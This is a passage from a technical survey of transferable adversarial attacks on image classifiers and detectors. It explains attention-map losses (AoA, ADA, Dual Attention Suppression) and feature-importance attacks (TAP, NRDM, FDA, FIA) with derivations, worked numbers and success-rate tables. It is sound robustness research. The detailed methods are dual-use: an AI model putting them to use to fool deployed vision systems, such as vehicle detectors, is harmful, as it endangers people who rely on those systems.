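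The compute needed depends on how far down the network the map's backward pass goes. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, a backward pass takes about 2 by a common rule of thumb, so an ordinary attack step takes 3. A saliency map that reaches the pixels takes 3 units to compute and about 6 more to differentiate, which is three times the ordinary step in total. Memory use also rises, because the software must keep the intermediate values of both passes. A Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer takes much less compute, since its backward pass covers only the few layers above.

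In many convolutional networks, the second derivatives of the class score are zero almost everywhere. ReLU units, max pooling and test-time batch normalisation are all piecewise linear, so the score is too, and its gradient is constant within each piece. Suppose the score depends on one activation $a$ as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$. The slope is 2 while $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and −1 above 1, so the channel supports the class at $a = 0.9$ and counts against it at 1.1. The second derivative at 0.9 is still zero, so it doesn't reflect the nearby change in slope. The attack can still change the map through the activations, but its gradient leaves out the slope changes that a larger step could cause. If the map were made only of raw gradients, the attacker would have no direction to follow. Networks with smooth activation functions, including most vision transformers, don't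 have this problem.

The same algebra raises a question about what a map loss adds. ResNet-50 averages each of its last feature maps over all positions and then applies one linear layer. If that layer has weight $v_k$ for channel $k$ and a constant $b$, Grad-CAM gives $w_k = v_k/Z$, where $Z$ is the number of positions, and adding up the map before the ReLU step gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k v_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) = y^c - b$$

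The map's values sum to the class score, apart from a constant, so an attack that only shrank this sum would be equivalent to attacking the score. A loss on this layer's map can add to a score attack only through where the values fall in the map, or through the negative values that the ReLU step removes.

### Attack on Attention

Attack on Attention (AoA), by Chen and colleagues, uses a finer map called SGLRP. SGLRP is derived from layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the softmax output and gives a score to every colour value in the image. Chen and colleagues note that the attack could use any other map whose gradient with respect to the image is practical to compute. They write the map for image $x$ and class $y$ as $h(x, y)$ and measure its size as $\|h\|_1$, the sum of its absolute values. They tried four losses, each of which the attack minimises.

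The suppress loss is the size of the map for the correct class:

$$L_{\text{supp}}(x') = \|h(x', y)\|_1$$

The idea is that as the support for the correct class fades, another class will overtake it.

The distract loss ignores the map's strength and looks only at its layout. It divides each map by its largest value and rewards distance from the original:

$$L_{\text{dstc}}(x') = -\left\| \frac{h(x', y)}{\max h(x', y)} - \frac{h(x, y)}{\max h(x, y)} \right\|_1$$

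Suppose the original map of a four-pixel image is (4, 2, 1, 1). If the attack halves it to (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5), the suppress loss falls from 8 to 4, but the distract loss stays at zero because the layout is the same. If the attack rearranges it into (1, 1, 4, 2), the suppress loss stays at 8 and the distract loss falls to −2. Unlike the other three losses, the distract loss doesn't require a wrong class to gain support. The network only has to base its decision on irrelevant parts of the picture.

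The boundary loss brings in a rival, the class with the second-largest probability, $y_{\text{sec}}$. It compares the sizes of the two maps:

$$L_{\text{bdry}}(x') = \|h(x', y)\|_1 - \|h(x', y_{\text{sec}})\|_1$$

The log-boundary loss compares the same two sizes as a ratio:

$$L_{\log}(x') = \log\|h(x', y)\|_1 - \log\|h(x', y_{\text{sec}})\|_1$$

Both boundary losses need two maps per step. By the rule of thumb above, each step takes 1 unit for the forward pass, 4 for the two relevance passes and 10 to differentiate them, or about five times the computation of an ordinary step. The extra computation is minor for ten steps on one image but adds up over tens of thousands of images.

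### A difference or a ratio

Suppose the map for the correct class has size 100 and the rival's map has size 20. The boundary loss is 80 and the log-boundary loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If both maps grow tenfold, to 1,000 and 200, the boundary loss becomes 800 but the log-boundary loss stays at 1.61.

Chen and colleagues introduced the ratio because map sizes vary greatly between models, and they thought that normalising them might help transfer. But a constant factor should have no effect on the steps themselves. AoA divides its gradient by the gradient's average absolute value:

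$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t - \alpha \, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1 / N} \right\}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss and $N$ the number of colour values. If every map were ten times larger, the gradient of the boundary loss would be ten times larger too, and the division would cancel the difference. (The step also keeps the relative sizes in the gradient, which the sign function throws away. With $\alpha = 2$ and a gradient of (6, −1, 1, 0), the average absolute value is 2 and the attack moves the four values by −6, 1, −1 and 0.)

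The ratio probably helps for two other reasons. First, it gives more weight to strengthening the rival's map when that map is the smaller one. If the correct class's map has size 100 and the rival's has size 20, shrinking the first by 1 or enlarging the second by 1 lowers the boundary loss by 1. The same changes lower the log-boundary loss by about 0.01 and 0.05, respectively, so enlarging the rival's map counts five times as much. Second, an attack can lower the plain difference by shrinking both maps together, without bringing the rival any closer in relative terms. If the maps shrink from 100 and 20 to 10 and 2, the boundary loss drops from 80 to 8, but the correct class still leads by a factor of five. Once the rival leads, the attack can lower the boundary loss by enlarging both maps.

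The final AoA loss adds cross-entropy to the ratio:

$$L_{\text{AoA}}(x') = L_{\log}(x') - \lambda \, L_{\text{ce}}(x', y), \qquad \lambda = 1000$$

The minus sign is there because the attack lowers the map ratio and raises the cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues chose a weight of 1,000 so that the two terms would vary by similar amounts from image to image. That seems odd if cross-entropy has its usual scale. A probability of 0.01 for the correct class gives a cross-entropy of 4.6, so the weighted term would be 4,600, while the log ratio is one or two. Perhaps their software averages the loss over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which would cancel the factor. If cross-entropy did dominate, AoA should behave much like an ordinary attack on the classification loss, and the results below show that it doesn't.

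### The test on ResNet-50

Chen and colleagues compared the losses with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They drew 200 random images from the ImageNet validation set, excluded those that the victim already misclassified, and repeated the experiment five times. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 25.5 out of 255, more than the usual 16. In practice, a limit on the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change per colour value) was stricter. Every attack stopped once the root-mean-square change exceeded 7, after about ten steps. For a 224 by 224 image, this is an $L_2$ norm of about 2,700, less than half the 6,200 from changing every value by 16. The success rates are therefore not comparable with those obtained under the usual limit.

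Dong and colleagues had suggested that momentum works partly by producing perturbations with a larger $L_2$ norm. That can't explain AoA's advantage here, because the stopping rule ends all the attacks at roughly the same $L_2$ norm.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five runs. PGD uses the cross-entropy loss as its objective. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, uses the gap between the raw score of the correct class and the highest raw score among the other classes. The last column is the unweighted average over the seven victim models.

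| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception | NASNet-Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 66.6 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| PGD | 67.8 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 38.7 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| Suppress | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 33.0 | 48.3 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 31.0 | 48.2 |
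| Boundary | 50.2 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| Log-boundary | 74.9 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 36.3 | 54.1 |
| AoA | 78.7 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 53.3 | 48.9 | 50.9 | 41.0 | 57.4 |

AoA beats PGD on every victim, by 10.9 points on DenseNet-121, 12.6 on NASNet-Large and 17.1 on ResNet-152. The reported spread between runs was mostly 2 to 5 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The suppress and distract losses do slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet-121. They beat it by 2 or 3 points on VGG-19, but that lead is less certain because it is within the spread.

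The boundary loss uses the same two maps as the log-boundary loss, but it does worse than PGD on all seven victims. Changing the difference into a ratio gains 16 points on average, while the log-boundary loss beats PGD by 10, so a badly chosen form can more than cancel the benefit of using the maps.

The CW row is some evidence that the map matters and that the gain doesn't come from the ratio alone. Softmax probabilities are exponentials of the raw scores divided by a common total, so the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the two scores. CW uses this difference, so it is roughly the log-boundary loss with class probabilities in place of map sizes, and it transfers no better than PGD. The comparison is imperfect because CW uses a hinge loss, which stops widening the rival's lead once it reaches a set margin. Still, it suggests that the map itself adds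 about 10 points. Adding cross-entropy contributes another 3.

### Other surrogates and other techniques

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison of CW, PGD and AoA with DenseNet-121, Inception-v3, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 as surrogates in place of ResNet-50. AoA had the highest transfer rate in all 35 pairs of surrogate and victim. Its lead over PGD ranged from 4.1 points (VGG-19 to ResNet-50) to 19.2 points (ResNet-152 to Inception-ResNet-v2).

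The choice of surrogate often mattered more than the choice of loss, and switching to VGG-19 generally helped an attack more than adding the attention map. In the same set of tests, plain PGD on VGG-19 fooled Inception-v3 71.8% of the time, while AoA on ResNet-50 fooled it 52.2% of the time. Against NASNet-Large, the figures were 63.9% and 39.6%. Chen and colleagues noticed that VGG-19's heat maps look much clearer than those of other networks and thought this might explain why its adversarial images transfer so well, but they didn't test the idea.

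Some techniques that use no map gave gains as large as AoA's. The scale-invariant method, SI, averages the gradient over progressively darker copies of the image, made by dividing the colour values by 2, 4 and so on. Applied to PGD on ResNet-50, it came within 4 points of AoA on every victim and was about 1 point better on average. SI also computes several gradients per step, so both methods need a lot of computation.

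But the two methods combine well. SI with AoA fooled DenseNet-121 in 90.5% of cases, against 81.2% for SI with PGD, and NASNet-Large in 57.9%, against 38.6%. Across the seven victims, the map loss added about 14 points with SI and 13 without it. If both methods removed the same kind of overfitting, the map loss should have added less with SI than without it, so they probably correct different faults. Combinations with momentum were less consistent. With momentum and random resizing, AoA's rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 78.4% to 74.1%.

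All of these victims are convolutional networks, as were nearly all classifiers in general use in 2020. The experiments therefore do not show how well an attack on a convolutional network's attention map transfers to a vision transformer.

### A generator that scatters attention

ATA and AoA each produce one perturbation per image by gradient ascent along a single path. *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Kim, Hong and Yoon, 2022) argues that such an attack easily settles on a perturbation that works well only against the surrogate. Its Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) trains a generator network that takes an image and a list of 16 random numbers and returns a perturbation. Different random numbers give different perturbations for the same image.

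The generator learns to maximise three terms:

$$L_{\text{cls}} + 10 \, \big\|A(x'_z) - A(x)\big\|_2 + 1000 \, \frac{\big\|A(x'_{z_1}) - A(x'_{z_2})\big\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}$$

$A$ stands for the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, multiplied by their Grad-CAM weights, and $x'_z$ is the image altered with random numbers $z$. The first term is the cross-entropy of the altered image. The second rewards a change in the weighted features, much as ATA does. The third rewards two perturbations of the same image for disturbing these features in different ways. Without it, the generator could produce a single pattern regardless of the random numbers.

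ADA keeps each channel's weighted feature map separate and normalises it, whereas Grad-CAM would add the maps into one heat map. Kim and colleagues found the normalisation necessary because a generator trained on unnormalised channels disturbed only the few with the largest values. The same could happen to any attack that measures distance between raw maps, since a few strong channels account for most of the distance.

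Kim and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others at the usual budget of 16/255. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ADA fooled Inception-v4 in 88.9% of cases and VGG-16 in 95.2%, against 42.9% and 53.1% for MI-FGSM. It also beat the feature importance-aware attack by Wang, Guo and colleagues on both models, by 4.7 and 9.6 points. That attack did better in some other pairings, including from Inception-v4 to Inception-ResNet-v2, where it reached 78.5% and ADA 67.6%. ADA had an advantage in this comparison because its generator learned from thousands of images, while the other attacks worked on one image at a time.

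Transfer was best overall when the map term had a weight of 10. Lowering the weight to 1 improved transfer to Inception-v4, the victim most like the surrogate, but reduced it to the others, as expected if the map term reduces overfitting. When the weight was too high, success fell on every model, including the surrogate, because the classification loss had too little influence on the attack.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the random numbers helped. They used the generated images to train classifiers on a smaller dataset, Caltech101, and then attacked those classifiers in four ways. Accuracy under attack was 3.2 points higher on average when the generator had been trained with the diversity term.

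ADA did less well in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Its average success rate over thirteen models, five of them defended, was 44.05%, the second lowest of seven generator-based and diffusion-based attacks. It reached 89.4% on VGG-16 and 75.9% on Inception-v3, but only 18.1% on a vision transformer. The best of the seven, LTP, trains a generator to maximise the distance between the feature maps of the clean and altered images, without weighting them by class. It averaged 75.07% and reached 53.5% on the same transformer. This shows that a generator can transfer much better than ADA without using an attention map, but the two attacks also differ in other ways, so it does not prove that the map is useless to a generator.

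### Detectors and painted objects

An object detector produces many boxes, each with its own class scores, so a map for one class score covers only part of the output. *Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability* (2020), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University thesis that also presents AoA, extends that method to detectors with an attack called ATTACTION, which works on the attention of several output nodes. On MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, ATTACTION halved the mean average precision of seven detectors that were not used to craft the perturbations. (Mean average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.) The altered images also badly disrupted semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class to each pixel, so the attack transferred to a different task as well as to other detectors.

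*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to the surfaces of objects instead of image files. It optimises a pattern on a simulated car so that models fail to recognise the car from many viewpoints. "Dual" means that the pattern should both draw the model's attention away from the car and look ordinary enough not to attract a person's attention.

For the model's attention, the method uses a relative of Grad-CAM and divides the resulting map into connected hot regions, meaning groups of adjoining pixels above a threshold. It then minimises

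$$L_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{G_k}{N - N_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of regions, $G_k$ the sum of the map's values in region $k$, $N_k$ the number of pixels in that region and $N$ the number in the whole map. Suppose a map of 100 pixels has one hot region of 20 pixels with value 0.9. Then $G$ is 18 and the loss is 18/80 = 0.225. Halving the values would bring it down to 0.1125. Splitting the region into two separate pieces of 10 pixels each, with the values unchanged, would bring it down to 9/90 = 0.1. The loss thus rewards both weaker and more fragmented attention.

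Because the loss is averaged over regions, though, a single new hot pixel outside the original region can lower it almost as much as halving the map over the car would. If the original region stays as it is and such a pixel appears, the loss falls to (18/80 + 0.9/99)/2, or about 0.117.

Two further terms keep the pattern smooth and close to a chosen everyday design, especially along the design's edges. The combined loss contains no classification term, so any misclassification has to come from the change in the map. This makes the attack a purer test of the idea than ATA or AoA. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that their attack outperformed earlier physical attacks, such as UPC and CAMOU, on both classifiers and detectors. Those attacks differ from it in many respects besides the loss, so the result doesn't show how much the map contributed.

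Few later attacks on classifiers have kept the attention map in the loss. Of the 17 attacks with specially designed losses in the 2026 benchmark, only ATA and the Multi-Feature Attention Attack are designed to disturb an attention map directly. The Multi-Feature Attention Attack builds its maps from gradients gathered across deep and shallow layers. The two attacks of the 17 with the highest average success, BFA and P2FA, act on individual internal features.

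## Weighting internal features by their importance

An attack can also act on the surrogate's internal activations without turning them into a heat map. Several early attacks of this kind change the activations as much as the perturbation limit allows. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), by Wang, Guo and colleagues, instead gives each activation a signed weight that estimates its contribution to the correct class, then lowers the weighted sum.

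### Distorting features without weights

TAP, which Zhou, Hou and colleagues introduced in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), adds two terms to the classification loss and maximises the total:

$$L(f(x'), y) + \lambda \sum_k \big\|T(f_k(x')) - T(f_k(x))\big\|_2 + \eta \sum_i \big|R_i(x' - x)\big|$$

Here $f_k(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $k$. The first new term sums the distance between the clean and altered images' features over the layers. $T$ takes the square root of each activation's magnitude and keeps its sign. Activations of 100 and 4 become 10 and 2, so the strongest channels dominate the distance less. In the last term, $R_i$ averages the perturbation over a small square of pixels. This rewards smooth perturbations, because rapid changes from pixel to pixel average out to nearly nothing. Zhou and colleagues expected convolutional filters to average out these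 rapid changes too.

The TAP paper argues for using internal layers because the gradient of the classification loss becomes extremely small as it passes back through a deep network. This argument is doubtful for an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, since shrinking a gradient doesn't change its sign. Even so, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, TAP cut Inception-v4's accuracy from 97.6% to 22.1%, while MI-FGSM cut it to 47.3%. The feature distance accounts for most of this gain, since an attack with only the smoothness term did slightly worse than I-FGSM on Inception-v4. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, though, TAP had no advantage over I-FGSM on Inception-v4.

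The Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM) drops the classification loss altogether. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, maximise the feature distance at a single layer:

$$L_{\text{NRDM}}(x') = \big\|f_k(x') - f_k(x)\big\|_2$$

The distance is zero for the unchanged image and has no useful slope there, so the attack starts by adding random noise. The attack needs no label, which lets it transfer to other tasks. Perturbations crafted on VGG-16 reduced the mean average precision of RetinaNet, an object detector, from 53.8% to 5.2%. But the method depended on the surrogate, and Naseer and colleagues reported that it could not produce enough distortion within the budget on Inception networks and ResNets.

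*FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) took a partial step towards weighting features by importance. At every layer, the attack compares each activation with the mean over all channels at the same position. It treats activations above the mean as support for the current prediction and lowers them, and it raises the rest. If two channels have activations of 6 and 2, the mean is 4, so FDA lowers the first and raises the second.

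The rule can misjudge whether a feature supports or opposes the prediction. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a channel that responds to grass may be very active and still count against "dog". Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledged that not all high activations support the prediction, but found the approximation usable. Their main tests measured damage to the surrogate itself, and FDA corrupted its deep features more than PGD did.

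A large distortion does tend to help transfer. *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) reports higher success rates for attacks that distort a middle layer more. Direction matters as well. In an experiment in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), some feature changes went equally far along a chosen guide direction but strayed more to the side, and these transferred worse. (The victim in that experiment shared the surrogate's lower layers, which makes it an easier case than ordinary transfer.)

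A plain distance measures how far activations move but not in which direction. Suppose a layer has two activations, 5 and 1, and the first supports the correct class while the second counts against it. Moving them to (3, 2) weakens support for the class and moving them to (7, 0) strengthens it, but both moves have length $\sqrt{5}$, so NRDM's loss is the same for both.

According to *NAT* (2025), generators trained to maximise feature distance, including LTP, mostly disrupt a small set of neurons that represent one concept, so a large distance does not mean that the damage is widespread. These generators also produce nearly the same pattern for every image.

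### How FIA works

FIA has two stages, and the first computes the weights. The attacker chooses one internal layer $k$ and makes $N = 30$ copies of the clean image, each with a random 30% of its pixels set to zero. For each copy, the attacker takes the gradient of the correct class's raw score, or logit, with respect to the layer's activations. The sum of the 30 gradients, scaled to unit length, is the aggregate gradient:

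$$\Delta = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial f_k(x \odot M_n)}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $M_n$ is a random mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies two arrays element by element, and $C$ is the Euclidean length of the sum. A positive weight means raising the activation would raise the correct class's score, on average over the copies, and a negative weight means the opposite.

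The result is much more detailed than a Grad-CAM map. For VGG-16, Wang, Guo and colleagues used the layer conv3_3, which has 256 channels on a 56 by 56 grid, so $\Delta$ contains 802,816 weights. Grad-CAM would average these into 256 weights, one per channel, and then discard the negative part of the map. FIA keeps the negative weights because they determine which activations to raise.

Dropping pixels destroys fine detail but leaves the shape and general texture of the object. Wang, Guo and colleagues expect gradients for features of the object to stay consistent across the copies, and gradients for model-specific features to fluctuate and cancel when averaged. Suppose three copies give gradients of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 for one feature, and 2, −2.5 and 0.8 for another. In the first copy alone, the second feature looks more than twice as important as the other. Averaging over all three copies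 gives the two features weights of 1 and 0.1.

This removes only what varies with the mask. A feature that survives every mask keeps its weight, even if only the surrogate relies on it. Running 30 masked copies of an image through one network cannot reveal such a feature, but comparing the 30 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained could, because the other networks would not share it.

In the second stage, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and minimises the weighted sum of the altered image's activations:

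$$L_{\text{FIA}}(x') = \sum_i \Delta_i \, f_k(x')_i$$

Suppose the weights for the two activations above are 0.8 and −0.6. The clean image's activations, (5, 1), give a loss of 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. Moving them to (3, 2) lowers the supporting feature and raises the opposing one, which reduces the loss to 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Moving them to (7, 0) increases it to 5.6. FIA therefore assigns different losses to two moves that NRDM could not distinguish.

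Wang, Guo and colleagues update the pixels as in MI-FGSM, with the usual budget and ten steps. They replace the cross-entropy gradient with that of $L_{\text{FIA}}$ and reverse the sign of each step, because the attack minimises its loss. The weighted sum has a nonzero gradient at the starting image, so FIA needs neither random noise nor a classification loss to take its first step.

### How far FIA departs from a plain gradient attack

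The chain rule shows that FIA is closer to a plain attack than its loss suggests. The following derivation comes from the definitions above and not from the FIA paper. Suppose that every path from the image to the output passes through layer $k$. Let $J_k(x)$ be the matrix that gives the rate of change of each activation in the layer with respect to each colour value. The input gradient of the correct class's logit is then

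$$\nabla_x z_y(x) = J_k(x)^\top \, \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial f_k(x)}$$

and the gradient of FIA's loss is

$$\nabla_{x'} L_{\text{FIA}}(x') = J_k(x')^\top \, \Delta$$

Suppose the attacker skips the averaging and takes $\Delta$ from the clean image alone, so that $\Delta = \frac{1}{C}\,\partial z_y / \partial f_k(x)$. At the first step, $x' = x$, so the second gradient equals the first divided by $C$. Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the sign, so FIA's first step is the same as that of a plain attack that lowers the correct class's logit, whichever layer the attacker chose.

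If raising one colour value by one unit raises the two activations by 1 and 2, FIA's loss changes by 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4. Ordinary backpropagation combines the same numbers to compute the logit's gradient with respect to the input, so both attacks raise that colour value.

Unlike the plain attack, FIA averages when computing its weights, which changes them from the first step on, and then keeps them fixed, which matters from the second step on. In *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the gradient of MI-FGSM in the same way. At each step, MI-FGSM also follows a weighted sum over the activations, but it recomputes the weights from the current altered image. Zhu and colleagues fix the weights because, they argue, recomputed weights depend more and more on the surrogate as the attack proceeds.

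If the weights are not averaged, fixing them amounts to replacing all the layers above $k$ with their linear approximation at the clean image. An invented example shows why this could help transfer. Suppose a feature has activation $h = 5$, the surrogate's class score depends on it as $\max(h - 3, 0)$, and the victim's as $\max(h - 1, 0)$. A plain attack lowers $h$ until it reaches 3, where the victim still has a score of 2. Below that, the surrogate's gradient is zero, so only momentum, if the attack uses it, can push $h$ lower. FIA's fixed weight stays at 1, so it keeps lowering $h$ and can reduce the victim's score to 0 as well.

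But a fixed weight can also become wrong as $h$ changes. If the surrogate's score rose again once $h$ fell below 3, FIA would keep lowering $h$, which would weaken the attack on the surrogate and probably on any victim that behaved similarly.

### Results on undefended networks

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 ImageNet-like images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. The table gives attack success rates in per cent with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They refer to MI-FGSM as MIM. PIDIM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step and builds the perturbation in patches; neither technique uses attention or saliency maps.

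| Model under test | MI-FGSM | PIDIM | NRDM | FDA | FIA | FIA with PIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 100.0 | 98.1 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Inception-v4 | 41.6 | 70.5 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 83.5 | 87.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 38.8 | 66.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 33.1 | 61.8 | 42.6 | 29.6 | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.7 | 56.3 | 31.8 | 25.5 | 64.9 | 74.4 |
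| VGG-16 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 71.4 | 82.4 |
| VGG-19 | 38.3 | 56.0 | 39.2 | 30.5 | 73.3 | 84.1 |

FIA roughly doubles the success rate of MI-FGSM on every victim and leads PIDIM by 8.6 to 17.3 points. It loses less than two points on the surrogate.

The comparison favours FIA somewhat, because computing the weights takes 30 extra gradients on top of the ten attack steps. Processing the 30 copies together may keep the extra time small, but it doesn't reduce the extra computation. In the paper's appendix, *Supplementary*, Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore gave the other attacks 40 steps each. PIDIM rose to 78.6% on Inception-v4, which cut FIA's lead there from 13.0 points to 4.9, but fell to 53.3% on ResNet-50. FIA still leads by 4.9 to 12.6 points when compared with the better of PIDIM's two runs on each victim.

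Wang, Guo and colleagues say that the other attacks tend to get worse with more steps because they overfit. MI-FGSM did get worse on most victim models, but NRDM improved from 60.3% to 74.8% on Inception-v4 and FDA from 42.4% to 57.3%, so ten steps were too few for those two. FDA was also at a disadvantage because the tests applied it to the same single layer as FIA, whereas its designers apply it to every layer.

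The original NRDM results confirm that the number of steps matters. Naseer and colleagues used the same competition images and budget, but ran 100 steps. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, their version reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 6.2%, a success rate of 93.8%. In the FIA paper, NRDM reaches only 72.8% on this pair and FIA reaches 95.6%. The two papers report similar results for MI-FGSM (81.3% and 81.1%), so a difference in the images or the victim probably doesn't explain the discrepancy for NRDM. With enough steps, a label-free feature distance apparently comes within two points of FIA here, though the gap is wider on ResNet-152, where NRDM reaches 84.4% and FIA reaches 95.3%.

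As with Attack on Attention, the choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the method. MI-FGSM with VGG-16 as the surrogate fooled Inception-v4 almost as often as FIA with Inception-v3. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks give the attack a larger search space, which makes it harder to avoid solutions that fit only the surrogate, but they did not test this.

Combining enough map-free techniques can also match FIA. SI-NI-TI-DIM uses scaled copies, look-ahead momentum, shifted copies and random resizing. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it came within two points of FIA on both Inception victims and beat it on all four others, including by 9.3 points on VGG-16. Adding FIA to this combination raised its success rate by about 12 points on average, to between 85.5% and 90.8%. FIA's weights therefore seem to provide a benefit that varying the input does not.

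FIA's gain may depend on the models recognising objects. Zhu and colleagues ran both FIA and MI-FGSM against detectors of AI-generated images, with one detector as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255. FIA reduced one victim's average accuracy to 40.4%, compared with 51.7% for MI-FGSM. On the other four victims, the two attacks were within 1.3 points of each other. This agrees with the idea that FIA works by finding features of objects, since a detector may rely on faint traces spread over the whole picture. The evidence is weak, though, because two of those four victims averaged only about 60% accuracy before any attack, which left little room for either method to reduce it.

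### Averaging and the choice of copies

The FIA paper includes an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which of them matter. It compares three losses, each of which the attack maximises:

$$L_1 = \sum \big|f_k(x) - f_k(x')\big|, \qquad L_2 = \sum \Delta_{\text{clean}} \odot \big(f_k(x) - f_k(x')\big), \qquad L_3 = \sum \Delta \odot \big(f_k(x) - f_k(x')\big)$$

The first has no weights, the second takes its weights from the clean image alone, and the third uses the aggregate gradient. Since $f_k(x)$ is constant, maximising $L_3$ is the same as minimising FIA's loss. $L_3$ beat the other two by a large margin on every victim. By the derivation above, $L_2$ starts out as a plain attack on the logit and diverges from it only because its weights stay fixed. The gap between $L_2$ and $L_3$ is therefore good evidence that the averaging helps.

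The ablation doesn't measure how much fixing the weights contributes. Measuring this would require an attack that recomputes the averaged weights at every step. The ablation also doesn't include shuffled weights, which would test whether $\Delta$ has to match the right features.

Wang, Guo and colleagues varied the drop rate from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of copies from 5 to 40, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. A drop rate of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best against undefended victims. At 0.5, success fell sharply, probably because the masks destroyed the structure that the averaging should preserve. Against defended victims, a lower rate of about 0.1 worked best. Adding copies helped, but with diminishing returns. If the fluctuations in the copies are independent, the noise in their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies. Going from 5 copies to 30 then cuts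 the noise by a factor of about 2.4, while going from 30 to 40 removes only 13% of what remains.

The kind of alteration matters more than one might expect from the reasoning behind FIA. In *Supplementary*, Wang, Guo and colleagues replaced the masks with other ways of degrading the image and attacked Inception-v4 from Inception-v3:

| Alteration of the copies | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random pixel dropping | 83.5 |
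| Gaussian noise | 65.8 |
| Median filter | 62.5 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 60.2 |
| JPEG compression | 59.8 |

Like the masks, all four alternatives remove or disturb fine detail and leave the object recognisable, but they score below PIDIM's 70.5%. FIA's lead over the map-free attacks therefore depends on using masks. Filtering, smoothing and compression may do worse partly because they give the same result every time unless their strength varies, so averaging the copies has no effect. This can't explain the poor result for Gaussian noise, which differs in every copy as the masks do.

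Given these numbers, it makes sense that later work has concentrated on how to compute the weights. For example, *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and Wang, 2025) keeps FIA's loss and changes only the copies. Wang and colleagues call the weights crucial in their 2026 benchmark.

### Why middle layers work best

FIA transferred best when it targeted the middle layers of both Inception-v3 and VGG-16. Wang, Guo and colleagues explain that early layers detect basic patterns but not what distinguishes the classes, while late layers process the features in ways specific to one model. They base this on *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), which reports that the best layers to attack separate the classes well but do not correlate too strongly with the surrogate's own output.

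This conflicts with the choice of layer for Grad-CAM, whose maps are clearest in the last convolutional layers. Apparently, a layer that gives a clear map of the surrogate's decision does not necessarily give weights that transfer well. Woerl and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from a lower layer varied more between networks, so the advantage of middle layers probably does not come from more stable maps.

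*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) offers a more geometric explanation. Its method, ILA, starts with a finished adversarial image and increases the image's effect on one layer, while roughly keeping the direction of that effect. In later layers, this direction is closer to one that fools many networks. The surrogate's decision is also closer to a linear function of the features, so moving in a fixed direction works better. At the last layer the surrogate's decision is exactly linear, but Huang and colleagues suspect that the boundary different networks share is not linear, so an attack on that layer would fit the surrogate too closely.

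To test the last point, they added three layers near the top of a ResNet-18, with or without non-linear activation functions between them. As they had predicted, transfer declined less in the late layers of the version with non-linear functions. FIA also follows a fixed direction in feature space, so the same trade-off could apply to it, although its direction comes from averaged gradients rather than an earlier attack.

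### Choosing the layer without the victim

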